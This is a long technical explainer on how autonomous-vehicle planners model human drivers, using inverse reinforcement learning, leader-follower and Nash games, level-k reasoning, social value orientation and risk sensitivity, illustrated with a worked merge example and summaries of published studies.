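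| Beta | Chance the human keeps going (q) | Value of entering | AV's decision (waiting is worth −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −50 | Yield |
| 0.02 | 12.3% | −12.3 | Yield |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | −0.7 | Enter |
| 0.1 | 0.006% | −0.006 | Enter |

The decision changes at a beta of about 0.032. A planner can also estimate beta for each driver, but any single value leaves two problems.

Suppose an engineer decides that a crash penalty of −100 is too lenient and makes it −1,000 for both cars, with beta still at 0.02. The AV should now enter only if q is below 0.4 per cent, which is a stricter threshold. But the larger penalty also applies to the modelled human, so q falls from 12.3 per cent to about two in a billion, and the AV switches from yielding to entering. The formula makes mistakes exponentially rarer as the penalty for them grows, whereas a driver who is looking at a phone does not weigh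 the penalty at all.

The other problem is that the answer depends on how the engineer lists the options. If the list contains four slightly different ways of braking, each worth −2, and one way of keeping going, then at a beta of 0.02, q drops from 12.3 to 3.4 per cent and the AV enters, although the driver has not changed.

### How inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a driver's reward function from recorded driving. The common version searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the noisy-rational formula. It starts from a guess and corrects each weight in proportion to a difference:

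correction to w ∝ amount of the feature in the recordings − amount the model predicts

Suppose recordings show 100 drivers who each found an AV in front of them, of whom 99 braked and one collided. With a beta of 0.02 and a collision weight of −100, the model predicts about 12 collisions. The algorithm therefore makes the collision weight more negative until the model predicts one collision, at a weight of about −232. Keeping the weight at −100 and raising beta to 0.047 fits the data equally well. Because the formula contains only the product of beta and the reward, researchers often leave beta out and scale the weights instead.

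In real driving, the sum in the formula runs over every trajectory a car could take, which is too many for any computer to list. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the modelled driver's options to about 30 trajectories, each 5 seconds long. Each trajectory ends in the present lane or a neighbouring one, with a target speed within 5 m/s of the current speed. The software simulates each candidate, adds up its features and repeats the correction above until the weights settle. This takes about 18 minutes for one driver.

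Recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no crashes, so they provide little evidence of how strongly drivers want to avoid one. Huang and colleagues found that their model fitted better with the collision weight fixed at −10 than with a learned weight, so they chose the value that matters most in the merge instead of estimating it from data.

### Planning through the human's best response

Strictly, the AV and the human are two players in a game, and neither knows the other's reward function. Sadigh and colleagues chose not to solve this game, because the computation is prohibitive and because people do not solve games while they drive. They simplified the problem by fitting the human's reward weights beforehand, from the recorded driving of one person in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes, and by planning only a short time ahead. They also assumed that over so short a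 time the human can see where the AV is heading and responds to its actual plan.

This leaves one optimisation inside another. Write u for the AV's plan and r for the human's response:

r\*(u) = the r that maximises R_human(u, r)

best plan = the u that maximises R_AV(u, r\*(u))

The inner line is the human's best response, the action that is best for one driver given what the other does. In the merge, the human does best to yield if the AV goes (−2 against −100) and to go if the AV yields (0 against −3). The outer line compares the AV's rewards in these two cases, 0 for going and −4 for yielding, so the AV goes. A game in which one side commits first and the other responds is called a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

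Real plans consist of continuous steering and acceleration, so the planner improves u by following the slope of its reward:

slope = ∂R_AV/∂u + ∂R_AV/∂r × dr\*/du

The term on the left of the plus sign covers the direct effect of the AV's own motion. The other covers the effect that reaches the AV through the human, and a predict-then-plan system leaves it out. Its last factor, dr\*/du, is how much the human's response shifts when the plan shifts. No formula for r\* exists, but at the human's best response the slope of the human's reward, ∂R_human/∂r, must be zero, and it must stay zero as u changes and the human readjusts. Differentiating that condition gives

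dr\*/du = −(∂²R_human/∂r²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_human/∂r∂u

The computer can evaluate both second derivatives directly, because the planner has the human's reward function as a formula.

In an invented example, let u be the AV's position, from 0 (beside the line) to 1 (fully in the lane), and let r be the human's braking on the same scale. The human dislikes braking and any intrusion that braking has not offset, so R_human = −r² − (u − r)². The AV wants to be in the lane but dislikes a tight gap, so R_AV = −(1 − u)² − 4(u − r)². The second derivatives of R_human are −4 with respect to r and 2 with respect to r and u, so the human's best response r\* has dr\*/du = 1/2, and the human brakes half as much as the AV intrudes. A planner that accounts for this response moves to u = 0.5, while one that forecasts no braking moves only to 0.2. If the second planner repeatedly updates its forecast to match the human's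 observed braking and replans, it moves forward gradually and stops at 0.33, which is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither driver gains by changing only their own.

The AV therefore gets further into the lane by leading, but this leaves the human worse off. The AV's loss falls from 0.56 at the equilibrium to 0.50 under the leader's plan, while the human's rises from 0.06 to 0.13.

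Following the gradient leads only to the nearest good plan. Merging ahead of a car and merging behind it are separate solutions, and the plans between them cause a collision. An optimiser that starts from a plan to merge behind will therefore usually stay with merging behind, even if merging ahead would score better.

### What the planner did with simulated and real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues first gave the AV an extra reward for affecting the human in a particular way, without programming any manoeuvres as signals. When they rewarded it for slowing the human, it merged in front and the human had to brake. When they rewarded it for moving the human to one side, it straddled two lanes and the human moved into the third. At an intersection, the AV backed up slightly so that the human would go first. Some of this behaviour also appeared when the AV was only trying to reach its destination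 quickly, since merging ahead and relying on the human to brake is faster than waiting.

Ten people then drove against the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a flat view of the road. They drove more slowly when the AV was trying to slow them, moved towards the side it was steering them to, and went first at the intersection more often when it backed up. These differences were all statistically significant. The drivers' motion did not closely match the model, but the test did not require it to. Almost anyone slows down when a car pulls in just ahead, and the IDM predicts that too. The experiment showed that the AV could influence people in the intended direction, but it did not measure how often a person refuses, which q depends on.

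Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, add that such a simulator resembles a video game. Participants are in no danger, feel no motion and do not see the other car loom, so they may respond differently on a road.

A single set of weights also treats every driver alike. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) instead have the AV keep a belief over several reward functions and update it with the noisy-rational formula as the likelihood. They also add a bonus to the AV's reward for reducing the uncertainty in that belief. This leads the AV to probe the driver by nudging into the lane, braking lightly in front of the human or inching into an intersection, because attentive and distracted drivers respond to these moves differently.

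The group tested the probing with eight people aged 21 to 26. Each drove against both the probing planner and a passive one, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. When the AV nudged towards an attentive driver, the driver kept a larger distance. With a distracted driver, the AV returned to its own lane. Probing gave better estimates than passive observation for both kinds of driver. Averaged over time and both planners, the AV gave a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the person was attentive and 0.34 when the person was on the phone.

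That separates the two groups, but with far less certainty than a merge requires. If attentive drivers always yield and distracted ones never do, the AV should enter only when the probability of "distracted" is below 4 per cent. The model of the distracted driver was also a guess. The researchers lowered the attentive driver's weight on avoiding collisions, which describes someone who cares less about a crash. A driver on a phone cares just as much but hasn't seen the other car, and may look up at any moment.

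### Looking further ahead with a hierarchical planner

A planner with a short horizon leaves out the later benefits of a manoeuvre. Suppose that changing lane loses 3 points over the first 2 seconds and then gains 1 point per second. A planner that looks 4 seconds ahead counts a loss of 3 and a gain of 2, so it stays in its lane. It makes the same choice in every later cycle.

Extending the horizon takes much more computation, because each extra second multiplies the ways in which the two cars can react to each other. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that full dynamic games are too demanding to solve in real time and divide the problem into two levels. The upper level solves a game over a long horizon, in which both drivers can keep reacting to each other, using a simplified model of how the cars move. The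 lower level plans a short, realistic trajectory as Sadigh and colleagues do, and the upper level gives it a value for each situation in which that trajectory could end. In the example above, a high value for being in the new lane after 4 seconds makes the lane change worthwhile.

The experiments compared the two-level planner with the short-horizon planner alone, and counted a manoeuvre as successful if the AV overtook the human and merged in front. In one scenario both planners merged, but the short-horizon planner was much slower. In a full overtaking manoeuvre, where the AV started behind the human in the same lane, the short-horizon planner passed the human's car but never moved into the left lane in front of it. The two-level planners completed the manoeuvre. One version of the upper level also tracked the human's sideways position, which let the planner consider two different strategies.

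The drawback of planning further ahead is that the AV relies on the modelled human for the whole manoeuvre. Both planners carry out only the first step of a plan before measuring the scene and planning again. But if the modelled human's reward weights are wrong, the hierarchical planner may already have begun an overtaking manoeuvre that made sense only because the modelled human would brake near the end.

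### Who gets to lead

Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The driving is more assertive because the AV always leads in this scheme. If the human led the merge instead, the human would get 0 by going, since the AV's best response would be to yield, and −2 by yielding, since the AV's best response would be to go. The human would therefore go and the AV would wait, even though the payoffs are the same as before.

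He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, make the planner infer the order. In their model each driver is either a leader or a follower. A follower picks the option with the best worst case. For the human in the merge, the worst outcome of yielding is −3 and the worst outcome of going is −100, so a follower yields. A leader assumes that the other driver is a follower and picks its best option accordingly. The two drivers may both be leaders or both be followers.

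| | Human follows | Human leads |
|---|---|---|
| **AV leads** | AV enters, human brakes (0, −2) | Both go and crash (−100, −100) |
| **AV follows** | Both wait (−4, −3) | AV waits, human goes (−4, 0) |

An AV that assumes it is the leader is right only when the human acts as the follower. The planner by He and colleagues therefore keeps a belief about the human's role and updates it by Bayes' rule, as the planners with lists of policies do.

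### Persuasive trajectories

He and colleagues also let the human's role change. Their simulated human watches the AV, forms a belief about whether it is leading, and tends to adopt the opposite role, so a driver who set out to go first can give way to an AV that moves like a leader. The planner therefore chooses its first few moves partly for their effect on the human's role. For each candidate trajectory, it considers both roles the human could hold now and both roles the human could hold after watching the AV, and it maximises the average reward over the four resulting branches.

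The search must find a plan with at least a 98 per cent probability of keeping the cars at least 7.5 metres apart over the whole 5-second horizon. This safety condition is a chance constraint. Unlike the expected cost used in the merge, it does not weigh the gain from a manoeuvre against the harm. With the same 2 per cent limit in the merge, the AV could enter at a beta of 0.05, where q is 0.7 per cent, but not at a beta of 0.02.

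He and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated intersection where both cars approached at about 4 m/s from about 20 metres away, and they ran each setting 1,000 times. When the AV only inferred the human's role and responded to it, it never went first against a human who began as leader. With the persuasive planner, it went first against such humans in 87.8 per cent of runs. There were no collisions or violations of the safety distance.

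The planner needs an estimate of the probability that the human will switch roles, and overestimating it had very different effects from underestimating it. When the AV assumed that the human would always switch but the true probability was 0.3, it still went first in 78.1 per cent of runs against a human who started as leader. One likely reason is that the simulated human has repeated chances to switch. If the chance is 30 per cent at each step, 83 per cent of drivers will have switched within five steps.

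Slightly underestimating the probability that the human would switch could stop the AV from persuading at all. Against a human who always switched, an AV that assumed a probability of 0.98 went first in 78.9 per cent of runs, while one that assumed 0.95 never did. He and colleagues attribute this difference to the chance constraint. An assumed 2 per cent chance of refusal just fits within the limit, but 5 per cent exceeds it, so the planner rejects every persuasive trajectory. An engineer would have to know human behaviour to within a few percentage points to predict how this AV will behave.

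All the human drivers were simulated, and they followed the same leader-follower model that the planner used to predict them. The settings did not include a driver who never gives way, since even the most stubborn one switched with a probability of 0.3. The results show that the planner can influence a driver who reasons as the model describes, but not whether people on a road revise their intentions in this way. He and colleagues list tests with human drivers as future work.

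### A test on 5,581 lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues tested whether people drive as the reward model predicts, a question the demonstrations leave open. They chose the driver model of Sadigh's group because its published code and mathematics were complete enough to copy, then rebuilt it and fitted it to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They used all 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 of the recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward function has no feature for that rule.

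They fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change and then tested the fitted driver model in the same scene. This was the easiest test available, because the model was tested on the lane change it had been fitted to and was also given the true future motion of all the surrounding cars. Fitting converged for 3,279 of the lane changes.

| What the modelled driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
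| Changed lane, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another vehicle | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

When failed fits are counted, the model reproduced 24 per cent of the lane changes. Those it did reproduce were riskier than the originals. As they crossed the line, the modelled drivers had an average closing rate corresponding to a TTC of about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the human drivers.

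Each driver's desired speed is unknown, so Siebinga and colleagues used the highest speed the driver reached in the recording. In 97 per cent of the failed fits they checked, the algorithm was moving towards a reward for departing from that speed, which breaks the calculation. Restricting the weight on such departures to negative values might have prevented many of these failures, but they left that for later work.

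They attribute the collisions to the closeness feature, whose size and shape are fixed so that only its weight can change. People who change lane on a busy motorway routinely move into the zone where the feature predicts discomfort. IRL can only fit this behaviour by giving the feature a low weight, as if the driver hardly minded being near other cars. The modelled driver then has little reason to leave the lane, since moving over would still be penalised, and little reason to brake, so it stays in the lane and hits the vehicle ahead. Because the feature is badly shaped, the fitted weights produce a more reckless driver than sensible hand-picked weights would.

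In the merge, this error reverses the AV's decision. If the human's fitted collision payoff is −1 instead of −100, a reward maximiser would rather hit the AV than lose 2 points by braking, so q becomes 1 and the AV never enters. Siebinga and colleagues similarly expect that a planner with this model could become too cautious, because it overestimates how aggressive people are.

The explanation is convincing for the cases they inspected, but the replica had another limitation whose effect the experiment cannot separate from this one. The modelled driver looked five steps ahead, as in the original planner, and each step lasted one video frame, or a twenty-fifth of a second, so the horizon was 0.2 seconds. In that time a car at the average speed of 29.7 m/s covers 6 metres, and at the highest sideways acceleration the replica allowed it moves about 3 centimetres towards the next lane. The modelled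 driver therefore cannot take into account the benefit of completing a lane change and responds only to the local slope of the reward. The slope of a smooth hump flattens near its centre. With a hump width of 15 metres, one of the two best values in their search, the push to brake is only about half as strong when the cars are 5 metres apart, centre to centre, as at 15 metres.

Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge the short horizon as a limitation but did not test a longer one. They argue that more data would not help much because the problem is in the features. A longer horizon might well have helped, but the collision weights would still have been low because of the shape of the feature. The test also ran each modelled driver for the full length of the recording, which lets small errors accumulate, whereas a planner corrects its forecast several times a second. The study did not measure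 any AV, and its shares of collisions and road departures do not translate directly into errors by one.

### Better results with a longer horizon

The model that Huang and colleagues published a year earlier avoids several of these problems. It plans 5 seconds ahead and includes a feature for the braking that a manoeuvre forces on other drivers. It also measures risk by the time gap to the cars in front and behind instead of by distance, the kind of change that Siebinga and colleagues recommend.

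| | Siebinga and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | German motorways | A US highway |
| Planning horizon | 0.2 s | 5 s |
| Measure of risk | Distance to other cars | Time gap ahead and behind |
| Collision weight | Fitted | Fixed at −10 |
| Recorded trajectories per driver | 1 | 35 |
| Test | Same scene as the fit | Other segments of the same trip |
| Measure of success | Same manoeuvre, no collision | Position error after 5 s |

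On 100 vehicles, half of which changed lane, the model with personal weights had an average position error of 2.07 metres after 5 seconds. The error was 2.68 metres with one set of weights for all drivers, 4.50 metres for the IDM with the lane-change rule MOBIL, and 4.99 metres for a model that assumed constant speed.

The comparison favours the reward model because its score is the error of the best of its three most probable trajectories, while the other methods were each scored on one. The advantage of personal weights is also less certain than it appears. Each driver's 50 segments of 5 seconds come from a trip of only 50 to 70 seconds, so the segments overlap heavily, and the 15 used for testing share much of their driving with the 35 used for fitting.

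The experiments with the features are more informative, because they compare versions of the same model. With one set of weights for all drivers, removing the feature for the braking a driver forces on others raised the error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, so drivers apparently do consider the trouble they cause. When the simulated neighbours kept to their recorded paths instead of reacting, the model fitted its training data slightly better but did worse on new segments, with an error of 3.17 metres. This log replay makes some manoeuvres look like certain crashes when the neighbour would have braked, so the algorithm infers the wrong reason for the driver avoiding them.

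Average position error does not show whether the model is safe to plan with. Siebinga and colleagues warn that a predicted trajectory can lie close to the recorded one and still pass through a car in the next lane, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often this happens with their most probable trajectories. Huang and colleagues' software took about 30 seconds to sample and evaluate one scene, though speed was not their aim. Neither study separately examines the driver whom a merging car cuts off, although that driver's choice determines q.

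## Simultaneous games, limited reasoning and social preferences

At a real merge, the two drivers often decide at about the same moment, each guessing what the other will do. A simultaneous game describes this situation, whereas leader-follower planning assumes that the human sees the AV's plan before responding to it.

Cars keep steering and braking for several seconds, so researchers model them with a dynamic game. It consists of the drivers, the state of the scene, equations for how each driver's steering and acceleration change that state, and a cost for each driver, added up over the planning horizon. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Let u_i be driver i's plan and J_i that driver's cost. The plans marked with a star form a Nash equilibrium if, for every driver i and every other plan u_i open to that driver,

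J_i(u_i\*, the others' u\*) ≤ J_i(u_i, the others' u\*)

### Three equilibria in one merge

The merge with fixed payoffs has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In one, the AV goes and the human yields. The AV would lose 4 points by waiting, and the human would crash by going. In the other, the human goes and the AV yields, and again neither gains by switching. Neither a crash nor a double wait is an equilibrium, because in both cases either driver would do better by switching.

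The merge also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding. The human goes with a probability of 4 per cent, the threshold worked out earlier at which the AV is indifferent about entering. If p is the probability that the AV goes, the human's expected payoff is −100p from going and −2p − 3(1 − p) from yielding. These are equal at p = 3/101, so the AV goes with a probability of about 3 per cent.

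In the mixed equilibrium, both cars wait in 93 per cent of encounters and crash in about one in 840. The AV averages −4, the same as if it always waited, and the human averages −2.97, which is worse than in either of the pure equilibria. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, nevertheless argue that an AV merging without communication must adopt "defensive mixed strategies". The equilibrium also has the human going 4 per cent of the time, which is an odd prediction because it depends only on the AV's payoffs. If the AV's crash penalty rises to 10,000, the predicted rate falls to 0.04 per cent, although the human's payoffs have not changed.

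A planner that computes a pure equilibrium controls only the AV's part of it. If the AV and the human driver act on different equilibria, they either both go and crash, as two leaders would, or both wait, as two followers would, even though neither has reasoned badly. If each chose between the two equilibria by tossing a coin, a quarter of merges would end in a crash.

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows the same failure in a simulated chase in which the pursuer and evader plan separately. The pursuer plans for an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader plans for one in which it turns left. Mutual waiting also appears in simulations. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) report on an earlier model in which every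 car chooses "stop" or "go" from a payoff table, and almost half of the runs with six cars ended in deadlock.

### How solvers find an equilibrium

The simplest method is iterative best response, in which each driver in turn picks the best plan against the others' latest plans. The planner in the previous section's invented example, where the AV is at position u and the human brakes by r, used this method when it repeatedly updated its forecast and replanned. Each round removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to the equilibrium at u = 1/3.

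Computing full trajectories round by round may take too many rounds. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) instead write down the conditions that each driver's best plan must satisfy and use an optimiser to find plans that meet them all at once.

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, solve a series of simpler games. Their method starts with a guess at every driver's strategy and simulates the resulting trajectory. Around that trajectory, it replaces the cars' motion with linear equations and each driver's cost with a quadratic function. A computer can solve this linear-quadratic game quickly. The method then moves the strategies only a small step towards the solution, because a full step often takes the cars so far from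 the simulated trajectory that the approximation no longer holds. It repeats this process until the trajectory stops changing.

On a 2017 laptop, the solver took under a quarter of a second to solve a game between two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection. The team also tested it on a small wheeled robot that crossed a room with two people in it. The robot replanned every quarter of a second, and starting each time from its previous solution brought the solving time below 50 milliseconds.

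*Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021) simplifies games in which any two drivers penalise closeness to each other equally. It defines one function, the potential, as the sum of every driver's private costs and each pair's closeness cost, counted once. When one driver changes plan, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's own cost. The plans that minimise the potential are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and an ordinary single-vehicle optimiser can find them.

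In the example with u and r, the AV's weight on closeness is four times the human's. Multiplying all of the human's costs by 4 makes the weights equal without changing what the human prefers. The potential is then (1 − u)² + 4r² + 4(u − r)², and its minimum is at u = 1/3 and r = 1/6, which is also the point that the rounds of best responses approach.

Kavuncu and colleagues timed their method against iterative linear-quadratic games on 1,000 random versions of a three-vehicle intersection with a 5-second horizon. Their method averaged 14 milliseconds, compared with 89 for iterative linear-quadratic games. The gap should widen with more vehicles, because their method avoids a factor of the number of vehicles cubed in the work per iteration. But they do not know whether a game with unequal closeness costs is still a potential game in general. These costs may well be unequal in traffic, since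 a driver looking at a phone reacts differently to closeness than an attentive one.

All of these trajectory solvers are local, so the answer depends on the starting guess. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran their solver from 500 random starts on a game in which three people swap places in a narrow hallway. Nearly all the solutions fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. Five runs ended in odd trajectories that brought people within half a metre of each other, and six others did not converge. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and the point it converges to may not be a local Nash equilibrium, because the approximation leaves out some of the effects players have on one another's costs.

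The solvers also produce different kinds of plan. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compute feedback strategies, which specify how each driver corrects when the cars depart from the expected path. The potential method computes open-loop plans, which fix every action in advance. An open-loop plan cannot include "edge forward, then enter if the human eases off", so the method undervalues edging forward, as MPDM's rollouts do. Replanning several times a second partly compensates for this.

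*ALGAMES* (2021) is a solver that also computes open-loop plans and handles hard constraints such as minimum distances. Its Nash equilibria produced more natural driving than leader-follower plans, in which the leader ignores the shared collision constraint and the follower has to adapt.

### Choosing and inferring the equilibrium

One way to choose between equilibria is to compare their total costs. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging*, list the AV's possible manoeuvres, including which gap to aim for and whether to probe along a line between the lanes. The surrounding traffic can either assert itself or yield. The planner simulates every combination, calculates the costs and picks the Nash equilibrium with the lowest total. In the merge, the total is 2 if the AV goes first and 4 if the human does, so the planner chooses for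 the AV to go first.

The simulated drivers follow a modified IDM that responds to cars before they enter the lane. The driver treats a car beside the lane as if it were already ahead, but at an exaggerated distance that shrinks to the true one as the car moves into the lane. The more the distance is exaggerated, the less willing the driver is to yield.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the traffic's cost for each response by one minus the probability the planner assigns to that response. In the merge, let b be the probability the planner assigns to the human asserting. If the AV enters, the human's weighted cost is 100(1 − b) for asserting and 2b for yielding. Yielding has the lower weighted cost until b passes 98 per cent, so up to that point the planner would select the equilibrium in which the AV goes first. A planner that minimises expected cost would wait once q exceeded 4 per cent. A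 later stage of Zhang and colleagues' planner enforces collision avoidance, but only against the simulated trajectories, in which the human yields. The AV's safety therefore depends on probing and on replanning in time.

Traffic law can also settle who goes first. In the intersection model by Li and colleagues, the car nearer the entrance has priority, then the car coming from the right, then the car going straight on over the one that is turning. The model can still deadlock when four cars arrive at once from four directions, because each must give way to the next. At a motorway merge, priority usually belongs to the main lane. An AV that always selected the equilibrium in which the main-lane car goes first would wait on the ramp as long as one that predicts other cars' motion before planning its own.

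A planner can also watch how the others move and infer which equilibrium they are following. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) tested this on three simulated players who had to move past one another. In the middle of the encounter, when the players settle who gives way, inferring the equilibrium gave considerably smaller prediction errors than choosing one at random. The simulated players were following one of the equilibria, but human drivers may not be. *Online Competitive Information Gathering* suggests repeating the equilibrium computation several times, so that the planner's samples cover more than one possible outcome.

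The other drivers' objectives may be unknown as well. *LUCIDGames* (2020) treats inferring them as an inverse game. While driving, the planner estimates the others' cost functions, solves the resulting game, compares the predicted trajectories with the observed ones and corrects its estimates. This extends IRL from one driver's choices to an interaction among several.

A driver's motion may not show whether the equilibrium they expect or their objective explains their behaviour. A driver in the main lane who holds speed may expect the AV to wait, or may care little about a collision. An AV that moves firmly towards the lane could persuade the first kind of driver to yield, but not the second. A planner that mistakes the second kind for the first will therefore press on when it should withdraw.

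### Level-k reasoning

Equilibrium requires each driver to predict the other correctly, which is a strong assumption for people who have a second or two to decide. Level-k models instead limit how many steps of reasoning each driver takes. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering how others will react. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. In the merge, if level-0 drivers hold course, level-1 drivers yield, level-2 drivers hold course, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels.

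| Level | Expects the other driver to | Choice in the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no expectation) | Go |
| 1 | Go | Yield |
| 2 | Yield | Go |
| 3 | Go | Yield |

A level-1 AV therefore yields to a human it assumes is level-0, and a level-2 AV enters in front of a human it assumes is level-1. More reasoning does not make a driver safer. A level-2 AV crashes with a level-0 human, and two level-2 drivers crash with each other, while two level-1 drivers both wait.

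Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*, built level-k drivers for a simulated three-lane highway. Their level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead is close or approaching and otherwise keeps going. Each higher-level driver learns by trial and error in traffic where everyone else drives one level below it. It is rewarded for speed and headway and penalised for effort and for entering another car's safe zone. Only one driver learns at a time, so the method can handle up to 30 cars, far more than most equilibrium solvers. But the drivers are not allowed to change lanes when a car in the next lane is close and approaching, so the model excludes contested cut-ins, which matter most when merging in dense traffic.

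A driver trained against a single level can make dangerous mistakes when other drivers reason at different levels. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) therefore trains a driver in mixed traffic to choose a level at every moment, based on what it observes. In simulated merges, this driver had fewer collisions than drivers with fixed levels. The simulation uses recordings from a California motorway to set the road layout and the cars' speeds and spacing. The drivers' decisions come from the training rewards, so the result does not show that people switch levels.

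Quantal level-k models add errors to the choices made at each level. The driver picks options with the noisy-rational formula, with a rationality parameter lambda (λ) in place of beta, and assumes that the other driver is one level below. Suppose that both drivers in the merge decide simultaneously and λ is 0.05. A level-1 human expects the AV to go, so q is 0.7 per cent. A level-2 human expects a level-1 AV, which will almost certainly wait, and goes 53 per cent of the time. The AV should therefore enter only if it estimates the chance that the human is level-2 at below about 6 per cent.

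*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) describes a planner that infers each driver's level and rationality while it drives. The planner is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty, and one of its five actions is to move half a metre towards the other lane to signal its intention. With one other car, its beliefs were correct in 85 to 87.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 81 per cent without this reward. The AV in the merge would need to be much more certain than that before entering.

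Two studies compared level-k drivers with recorded ones. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) measured how often each recorded driver took each action in each situation and compared these frequencies with the level-1, level-2 and level-3 policies. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) made a similar comparison with level-k policies trained using neural networks. Both used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions differ by more than chance would explain.

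Köprülü and Yıldız describe the match in such studies as reasonable, but passing the test is weak evidence when a driver meets a situation only a few times. If a model predicts braking 30 per cent of the time and the driver brakes on five of ten occasions, the difference could be due to chance. The theory also has three chances to fit each driver, because each driver is compared with three levels of reasoning.

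### Social value orientation

All the drivers so far care only about their own payoffs, yet people often brake to let a stranger in. Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own outcome against another person's. Schwarting and colleagues express it as an angle φ:

value to a driver = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0 degrees and ignores the other agent's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45 degrees, weighs both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90 degrees, considers only the other agent's. A competitive driver, at −45 degrees, values gaining more than the other agent. The table shows the formula applied to the human driver in the merge.

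| Human driver | AV goes first | Human goes first | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (90°) | 0 | −4 | −100 |
| Prosocial (45°) | −1.4 | −2.8 | −141 |
| Egoistic (0°) | −2 | 0 | −100 |
| Competitive (−45°) | −1.4 | +2.8 | 0 |

The egoistic driver prefers to go first, but the prosocial driver prefers to let the AV in, because the human loses 2 points by braking and the AV loses 4 by waiting. The preference changes at an SVO angle of about 27 degrees. However, both pure equilibria exist whether the human is egoistic or prosocial. If the AV waits, even the prosocial driver does better by going, since holding back would not help the AV. SVO therefore helps a planner predict who goes first only if the planner also assumes that drivers tend towards the equilibrium they prefer.

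The formula wrongly rates a crash above braking for the AV when the driver is competitive, because both cars lose 100 points in a crash and neither loses relative to the other. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) attributes the problem to the formula's need for separate rewards for each driver, since avoiding a collision benefits both. A planner could keep the collision penalty outside the weighting.

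Schwarting and colleagues estimate a driver's angle by predicting the car's trajectory for many candidate angles and giving more weight to those whose predictions match the observed motion. They tested this on 92 merges into congested traffic recorded on US Highway 101, using reward functions learned from the same recordings. The baseline planned for each driver as if the other cars were obstacles that kept to their lanes.

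| Prediction method | Squared position error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The last row shows the 25 per cent improvement that the team reports. This is a reduction in squared error, so the typical error in metres falls by about 13 per cent. The game accounts for only 5 percentage points of the improvement, and the rest comes from fitting the angle to each driver. The team did not test whether fitting another parameter, such as a driver's desired speed, would have helped as much.

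In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane was egoistic at 2 seconds, became more prosocial at 5 seconds while dropping back, and was egoistic again after the other car had merged. A lasting preference would not change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to describe how a driver is behaving at that moment. Estimates are also uninformative until the cars start to affect each other. In a simulated merge, the estimate settled on the true angle of 80 degrees only as the AV neared the end of its lane.

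Merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of this difference may reflect urgency, since a merging driver is running out of road. If the learned rewards understate that urgency, the fitted angle will make the driver appear more competitive than they are.

An engineer can also give the AV its own social value orientation angle. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) reports that tuning this angle can improve the players' collective result. But *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* notes a concern that human drivers may gradually learn to bully cooperative AVs.

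### Risk-sensitive drivers

Two drivers with the same payoffs may still choose differently because they weigh risks differently. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, replace a driver's expected cost with

risk cost = (1/θ) × log of the average of exp(θ × cost)

A positive θ gives extra weight to bad outcomes and describes a risk-averse driver, while a negative θ describes a risk-seeking one. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. Suppose the human in the merge must decide before knowing whether the AV will enter.

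| Human driver | θ | Goes if the chance of the AV entering is below |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 3.0% |
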